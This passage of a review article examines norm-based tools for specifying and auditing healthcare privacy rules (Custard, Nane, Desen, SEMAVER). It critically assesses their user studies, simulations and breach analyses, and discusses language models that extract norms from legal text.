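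Custard records the absence of an event as occurring at the deadline by which the event should have happened. If Alice opened a record at 1 p.m., had an hour to log out and did not, the violation would be timed at 2 p.m. Any later query would find it, even if nothing else had happened. Custard also links events through shared identifiers. If the log included a session number, a designer could tie each logout to its own session and rule out the backward matches in Dr Bob's log.

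Chopra and Singh prove that later events can never reverse a result in Custard, because Custard treats an event as missing only after its deadline has passed. A Custard rule about records and visits would therefore report Bob only once John had failed to arrive by the deadline. This delay is acceptable in an audit, but less acceptable when trying to stop a misuse in progress.

Custard norms can also refer to other norms, which Nane's grammar does not allow. For instance, the storage company can commit to declaring "out of compliance" any third party that breaks the ban on forwarding data more than twice in a year. This gives the patient something to demand after a violation. Custard offers less than Nane on authorizations because it assumes that software always grants authorized access. Nobody can violate an authorization in Custard, whereas a hospital can in Nane.

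Custard and Nane are partly complementary. Custard evaluates norms that someone has already written and does not list the ways to break them, which is Nane's first task. Custard would not identify Don either, because it depends on the same log. *Hercule* (2021), a later language for blockchain contracts, also computes the states of norms from events. Each party's own software reports these events, so a party who wanted to hide something might not report it.

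### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Kafalı and colleagues list several limits, including that Nane covers only the norms the analyst has stated, so it may overlook a misuse if a norm is missing. The reversed HIPAA formula suggests that a wrongly written norm is just as serious as a missing one, and Nane cannot check a formula against the law.

Some violations are also justified. A physician may have to open a record without consent to save a life. Nane does not weigh one norm against another, so it would report her access along with unjustified violations. An analyst can write an exception for emergencies, as in the refined prohibition above, but has to foresee each one.

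The published demonstration of Nane consists of Dr Bob's eleven events. Kafalı and colleagues did not test how Nane performs as the number of norms grows. They noted that some implementations of the Event Calculus are slow at live monitoring, and planned to try a faster one. They also did not test Nane on real incidents, which they expected to be subtler than their examples. The group later examined reported breaches in a separate study.

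### Deciding what to log, and what to defend against

The same three researchers had approached the logging problem differently five months earlier. In *Toward a normative approach for forensicability*, a three-page extended abstract, Kafalı, Singh and Williams (2016) proposed Lokma, a framework for writing logging rules. They described a general process for deciding which events to record, starting from what an attacker wants to achieve. They warned that people investigating a misuse may be unable to cope with a log that contains too much.

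What a system should log remains an open question. *When is logging sufficient* (2025) notes that logging standards usually prescribe the format of a log and rarely its contents. Nane gives a partial answer, since an analyst can identify the events that each norm mentions. For the rule on consent, these are giving consent and opening the record. But Don's case also required evidence of who was sitting at the computer, and neither event would have led a designer to record that.

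*Toward Normative Threat Models to Prevent Misuse*, a 2017 poster by Kafalı, Singh and Williams, proposes using norms to describe threats before a system is built. It presents a card game for studying how people make security choices. One side plays attacks, and the other plays defences based on mechanisms, norms and assumptions, which are also the parts of a Revani specification. The researchers planned to compare the results with attack and defence trees, which are diagrams of the steps in an attack and the possible countermeasures.

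The cards were still in development, and pilot studies with human players were in progress. Kafalı's CV mentions a security card game called "NormDefense", on which he supervised an undergraduate for a year, but lists no later publication about it.

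## Tests with analysts, simulated hospitals and reported breaches

The 2016 papers demonstrated Revani on one disaster scenario and Nane on an invented log. Three later studies by the same group come closer to practice, but none ran either tool. Two concern Desen, Revani's successor. One of these tested whether Desen's revision patterns help people write norms, and the other simulated a hospital under different specifications. The third study compared HIPAA with real breaches and, like Nane, is based on the assumption that this kind of harm can be described as a broken norm.

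### Students revising norms on paper

For the first study, Kafalı and colleagues chose 32 computer science graduate students from 68 people who answered an advertisement, and paid each $20. They divided the students into two groups with similar experience. Both groups received a tutorial on norms and a basic explanation of how to refine them. One group also received a guide to five of the revision patterns.

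The students then worked through three scenarios with pen and paper. In the first, a physician must not publish a patient's information online, may share it with a colleague, and may tell the family in an emergency. The students had to correct a draft that prohibited both publishing and sharing with colleagues, and let the physician tell the family at any time. The other scenarios concerned passwords and shared computers in a hospital, and access to exams, printers and servers in a university building.

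Kafalı and Ajmeri wrote a model answer for each scenario and marked the students' work against it. "Coverage" is the share of the model answer's norms that a student wrote down. "Correctness" is the share of the student's norms that appear in the model answer. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the patterns had no effect.

| Students | Measure | With patterns | Without patterns | p |
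|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Coverage | 65% | 62% | 0.66 |
| All | Correctness | 67% | 62% | 0.55 |
| No knowledge of norms | Coverage | 75% | 61% | 0.15 |
| No knowledge of norms | Correctness | 78% | 58% | below 0.05 |
| No industry experience of modeling | Coverage | 76% | 56% | 0.09 |
| No industry experience of modeling | Correctness | 79% | 57% | below 0.05 |

Across all the students, the patterns made no significant difference. The group with patterns took 63 minutes and the group without took 58, a difference that was also not significant. Most of the extra time went on the first scenario, when the students were still learning the patterns.

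The paper reports significant gains for inexperienced students, but its figures support this only for correctness. The subgroups were also small, since about 40% of the participants, or roughly a dozen people, were unfamiliar with norms, which leaves about six in each group. The table these figures come from contains fifteen comparisons, and the researchers do not seem to have tightened the significance threshold to account for that, although they did so in the simulation.

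If the dozen novices were evenly split, the remaining students must have scored about 60% for correctness with the patterns and 64% without them. Novices with the patterns would then have scored 18 points higher than more knowledgeable students with the patterns. Chance could easily produce this gap in groups of six and ten. Alternatively, the more knowledgeable students may have lost marks for valid solutions that differed from the model answer.

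The students rated the helpfulness of the patterns at 4.4 out of 5. But both groups wrote norms, so the study can't show whether norms work better than another way of stating requirements. The students also worked without the model checker, because Kafalı and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the patterns alone. The study therefore didn't test Revani's main claimed benefit, that software will catch the designer's mistakes.

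### A simulated hospital

The second study simulated a community of 100 residents with one hospital. At each step some residents fall ill, and their health declines until a physician treats them. When the community's average health falls below 75 out of 100, it declares an emergency and the hospital brings in outside physicians, who leave once the average rises above 85. Nobody may publish patient information, but during an emergency the hospital's physicians may share it with outside physicians and the patient's family.

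Kafalı and colleagues wrote three specifications for this hospital and assembled two more from the students' answers. They ran each one three times, for 10,000 steps, in eight settings, which varied the number of physicians, the amount of illness, and how often outside physicians obeyed the norms. For the specification that relied on software alone, they varied how often the controls worked instead of how often outside physicians obeyed.

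| Specification | Main features | Average unauthorized disclosures | Average survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms only | Norms govern publishing and sharing | 0.97 | 56.91 |
| Software only | Controls block publishing and enable sharing in emergencies | None | 34.48 |
| Mixed | Software blocks publishing, norms govern sharing | 0.19 | 59.15 |
| Students with patterns | Norms, including a duty to tell the family in an emergency | 0.95 | 61.71 |
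| Students without patterns | Norms, without that duty | 0.97 | 57.63 |

The paper's appendix labels the figures in the last column as average health and gives a range of 28.11 to 48.75 for survivors. One of the two sets of labels must be wrong, though the ranking is the same in both.

An overall statistical test found that the specifications differed in survival, but no single pair differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The results for leaks were clearer, with the mixed specification leaking significantly less than both the norms-only specification and the one students produced without patterns. This is unsurprising, since only the mixed specification of the three included software that blocked publishing.

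The high survival under the students' pattern-based specification also follows largely from an assumption in the simulation. A critically ill patient needs three steps of treatment, but has a 25% chance of recovering in two if the family knows about the illness. The pattern-based specification commits physicians to telling the family in an emergency. Under the specification from students who worked without patterns, physicians wait for the family to ask, which has a 50% chance of happening in the simulation.

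The students' scenario said only that physicians *may* tell the family, so this duty goes beyond the requirement. The specification also authorizes physicians to tell the family at any time but prohibits them from doing so outside an emergency. A hospital would have to resolve that contradiction before using the specification.

The simulation used only a few students' answers. After discarding answers with too many errors, Kafalı and colleagues had nine from the group with patterns and five from the other group. They then dropped five of the nine because these used no patterns, and two of the other group's five because these contained redundant norms. The duty to tell the family appeared in at least two of the four remaining pattern-based answers, so the advantage in the simulation may come from as few as two people. The five dropped answers also matter for the first study, because more than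 half of the good answers from students who had the patterns did not use them.

Kafalı and colleagues attribute the poor survival under software alone to controls that failed while a physician was treating a critically ill patient. But in a hospital with few physicians and much illness, the survival figure was 18.10 when controls worked 70% of the time and 18.36 when they worked 90% of the time. If failures caused most of the deaths, cutting them from 30% to 10% should have raised survival by more.

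Surprisingly, more illness usually led to better survival. Under the norms-only specification, with few physicians and high compliance, the survival figure was 36.40 when illness was rare and 61.01 when it was common. Survival rose with illness in every comparable pair of settings for every specification except software only. This is probably because frequent illness triggers an emergency, which brings in more physicians. Survival in this model may therefore reflect staffing more than privacy rules.

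Kafalı and colleagues say they did not intend their model of healthcare to be realistic. The simulation is most useful for finding out what follows from a designer's assumptions, and it is not evidence that changing a hospital's norms would save lives.

### Comparing HIPAA with reported breaches

In *How Good is a Security Policy against Real Breaches?*, Kafalı, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied real incidents, which the Nane paper had named as the next step. Their framework, SEMAVER, measures how closely a policy's clauses match the breaches that occurred. They took 1,577 breaches from a public list kept by the health department, HHS, and examined a random sample of 40 in detail.

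| HHS category | Breaches | In the sample | Coverage by HIPAA | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 191 | 7 | 78% | Malicious |
| Theft | 642 | 15 | 87% | Malicious |
| Loss | 129 | 5 | 40% | Accidental |
| Unauthorized access or disclosure | 338 | 10 | 32% | Accidental |
| Improper disposal | 58 | 3 | 83% | Accidental |

HHS had not classified the other 219 breaches. The researchers used the descriptions to classify 172 of them, but the remaining 47 had no description. Of the 1,530 classified breaches, 669 (44%) were accidental and 861 (56%) were malicious.

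This split depends heavily on how theft is classified, since theft makes up three-quarters of the malicious total. The paper describes theft as an employee opening records and disclosing them to outsiders. But it defines malicious misuse as attacks by outsiders, and accidental misuse as including attacks by insiders. By those definitions, all 642 thefts count as accidental, which would raise the accidental share from 44% to 86%.

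Neither figure measures honest mistakes. Don's snooping in Alice's session was deliberate, but it would fall under unauthorized access and therefore count as accidental.

### How SEMAVER scores a match

Two undergraduates wrote a norm for each breach in the sample and another for the HIPAA clause closest to it. They worked separately and then resolved their disagreements. Kafalı and colleagues cite Revani as showing that people can write norms with minimal training, although Revani reports no user study.

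SEMAVER compares the two norms with the help of an ontology, a diagram that links 104 concepts such as "physician" and "hospital". The similarity of two concepts is

property similarity ÷ (1 + number of links between them)

where property similarity depends on features such as who employs a person. The score for two norms of the same type is the average for their subjects, objects, antecedents and consequents. Norms of different types score 0.001.

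For example, one norm prohibits a physician from sharing information with a patient's family, except in emergencies. Another prohibits healthcare workers from sharing it with outsiders at any time. The subjects score 0.17, the objects 0.5, the antecedents 0.001 and the consequents 0.1, for an average of 0.19. The antecedents score so low because the second prohibition is unconditional, which makes its antecedent "true", and SEMAVER gives the minimum score to any condition compared with "true". This is harsh, since a prohibition that always applies also applies outside emergencies.

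A separate formula handles a policy norm that "covers" the broken one, meaning that anyone who satisfied the policy norm would also have satisfied the other. The antecedents and consequents then contribute 0.5 together, and the parties should contribute the other half. The printed formula is

0.5 + (subject similarity + object similarity) ÷ 2

If the parties are identical, this gives 0.5 + (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5, but similarity is supposed to be at most 1. The paper's own example of such a case scores 1, which matches dividing by 4 instead of 2. The formula is probably a misprint, but the paper does not include the program needed to check this.

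In that example, a contractor married to an employee opened patient records without authorization and disclosed information from them. The closest HIPAA clause lets a business associate pass patient data to a subcontractor only after obtaining "satisfactory assurances". The students turned it into a norm prohibiting contractors from opening or disclosing records without consent. The clause as quoted does not mention consent, so the perfect score depends largely on how the students wrote the norm.

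By contrast, the score was only 0.001 for a breach in which an employee emailed a questionnaire to patients and left their names visible to each other. The students described the broken norm as a commitment to use blind copy, and matched it to a clause that permits disclosing information to the patient concerned, which they wrote as an authorization. The score was low because commitments and authorizations are different types of norm. It would have been much higher if the students had described the breach as a violated prohibition on revealing patients' names and compared it with HIPAA's general ban on disclosure.

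### What 65% coverage means

Coverage averaged 65% over the 40 breaches. Weighting the categories by sample size gives about 84% for malicious misuse and 43% for accidental misuse, and Kafalı and colleagues conclude that HIPAA has larger gaps for accidents. If theft were counted as accidental, these averages would be 78% and 63%, and the difference would fall from 41 points to 15. Improper disposal, an accidental category with only three cases, is an exception, with 83% coverage.

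The 65% is the average similarity between pairs of norms, so it doesn't mean that HIPAA forbids or prevents 65% of breaches. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better prevention, and they left validating their measure to future work.

SEMAVER also doesn't address Nane's main difficulty, which is that the analyst has to write each norm before anything goes wrong. The students wrote theirs after reading what had happened, and almost any harmful act can be described as a broken norm in hindsight. SEMAVER used summaries of breaches, so it provides no evidence on whether a log would have revealed them.

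### Extracting norms from legal text

Revani, Nane and SEMAVER all require someone to translate rules into norms by hand. Kafalı and colleagues suggested in 2016 that language processing could automate part of this work. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 on 150 contract clauses, 50 of which they chose for their difficult logic. They asked the model for each norm's type, subject, object, antecedent and consequent. Besides the three familiar types, they included powers, which change other norms.

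The researchers describe the results as promising but give no accuracy score. Including the direction of each norm in the prompt helped, because the model had often named the right parties in the wrong roles. The model still confused what a party *may* do with what it *must* do, and left out details such as a 30-day notice period.

One clause forbids a company from referring business elsewhere unless its partner declines it. The model made the partner's refusal the antecedent, so the extracted norm forbids referral in the case where the contract allows it. Haque and Singh discuss other faults in the model's answer but not this one. Nane's human-written formula for HIPAA's disclosure rule contains the same kind of reversal.

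The researchers also had difficulty with the types. Haque and Singh explain that a right to terminate a contract is usually a power, but they present the model's label of "authorization" for a termination clause as correct. They also mark "prohibition" as the wrong type for the referral clause, although it contains the words "shall not". Experts would need to agree on the correct types before the model's accuracy could be measured reliably.

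GPT-3.5 is now far behind current models, and extracting norms has become cheap. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on US rulemaking, the small model GPT-5 mini extracted obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions from about 40,000 rule documents for $67.60, or less than a fifth of a cent each. At that price, a first draft of every norm in HIPAA would be almost free, and the remaining expense would be an analyst's time to check it.

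Part of the difficulty comes from how laws are written. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) notes that obligations often appear within conditions and exceptions, where simple pattern matching misses them. A clause can also oblige an organisation without requiring anything of its software, or affect the software without using a word like "must". Revani's separation of norms from mechanisms suits the first kind of clause, but an analyst who looks only for "must" and "may" will overlook the second.

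Some researchers therefore keep an expert in the process. In *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026), a language model drafts a formal rule from a passage of policy and an expert verifies it. In the paper's example, the rule allows a doctor to read a record only if she is the patient's designated physician. Even a perfect version of this rule would miss Don if Alice was his neighbour's designated physician.

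Experts make mistakes too. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, reworked part of an existing set of more than 900 formulas for the EU's data protection law and found a number of inaccuracies. They recommend that a technical expert and a legal expert write such formulas together, although their own trial did not include a lawyer. Software can check whether a system could enforce a formula, but a lawyer has to judge whether it matches the law.

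Language models may also help after the norms are written. When a requirement fails, Revani's model checker produces a counterexample, which a hospital manager would struggle to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that explains such counterexamples in ordinary language. The tool works on a different notation for social, legal and ethical rules, but the same idea would fit Revani.

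### Use by other researchers

No group outside Kafalı's circle of co-authors appears to have published a test or detailed criticism of Revani, Nane or Desen. Later work from the circle mostly builds on the shared idea of a norm. For example, Haque and Singh take their definitions from Singh's earlier work and cite Desen on the benefits of norms, but do not run it.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), by outside researchers, mentions Haque and Singh's extraction experiment and the errors they found. Researchers may need shared resources before they can compare methods systematically. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) proposes a common infrastructure for comparing ways of extracting and analyzing obligations, exceptions and conflicts. It also suggests that regulators structure rules more clearly from the start, which would give analysts and language models fewer chances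 to make mistakes.
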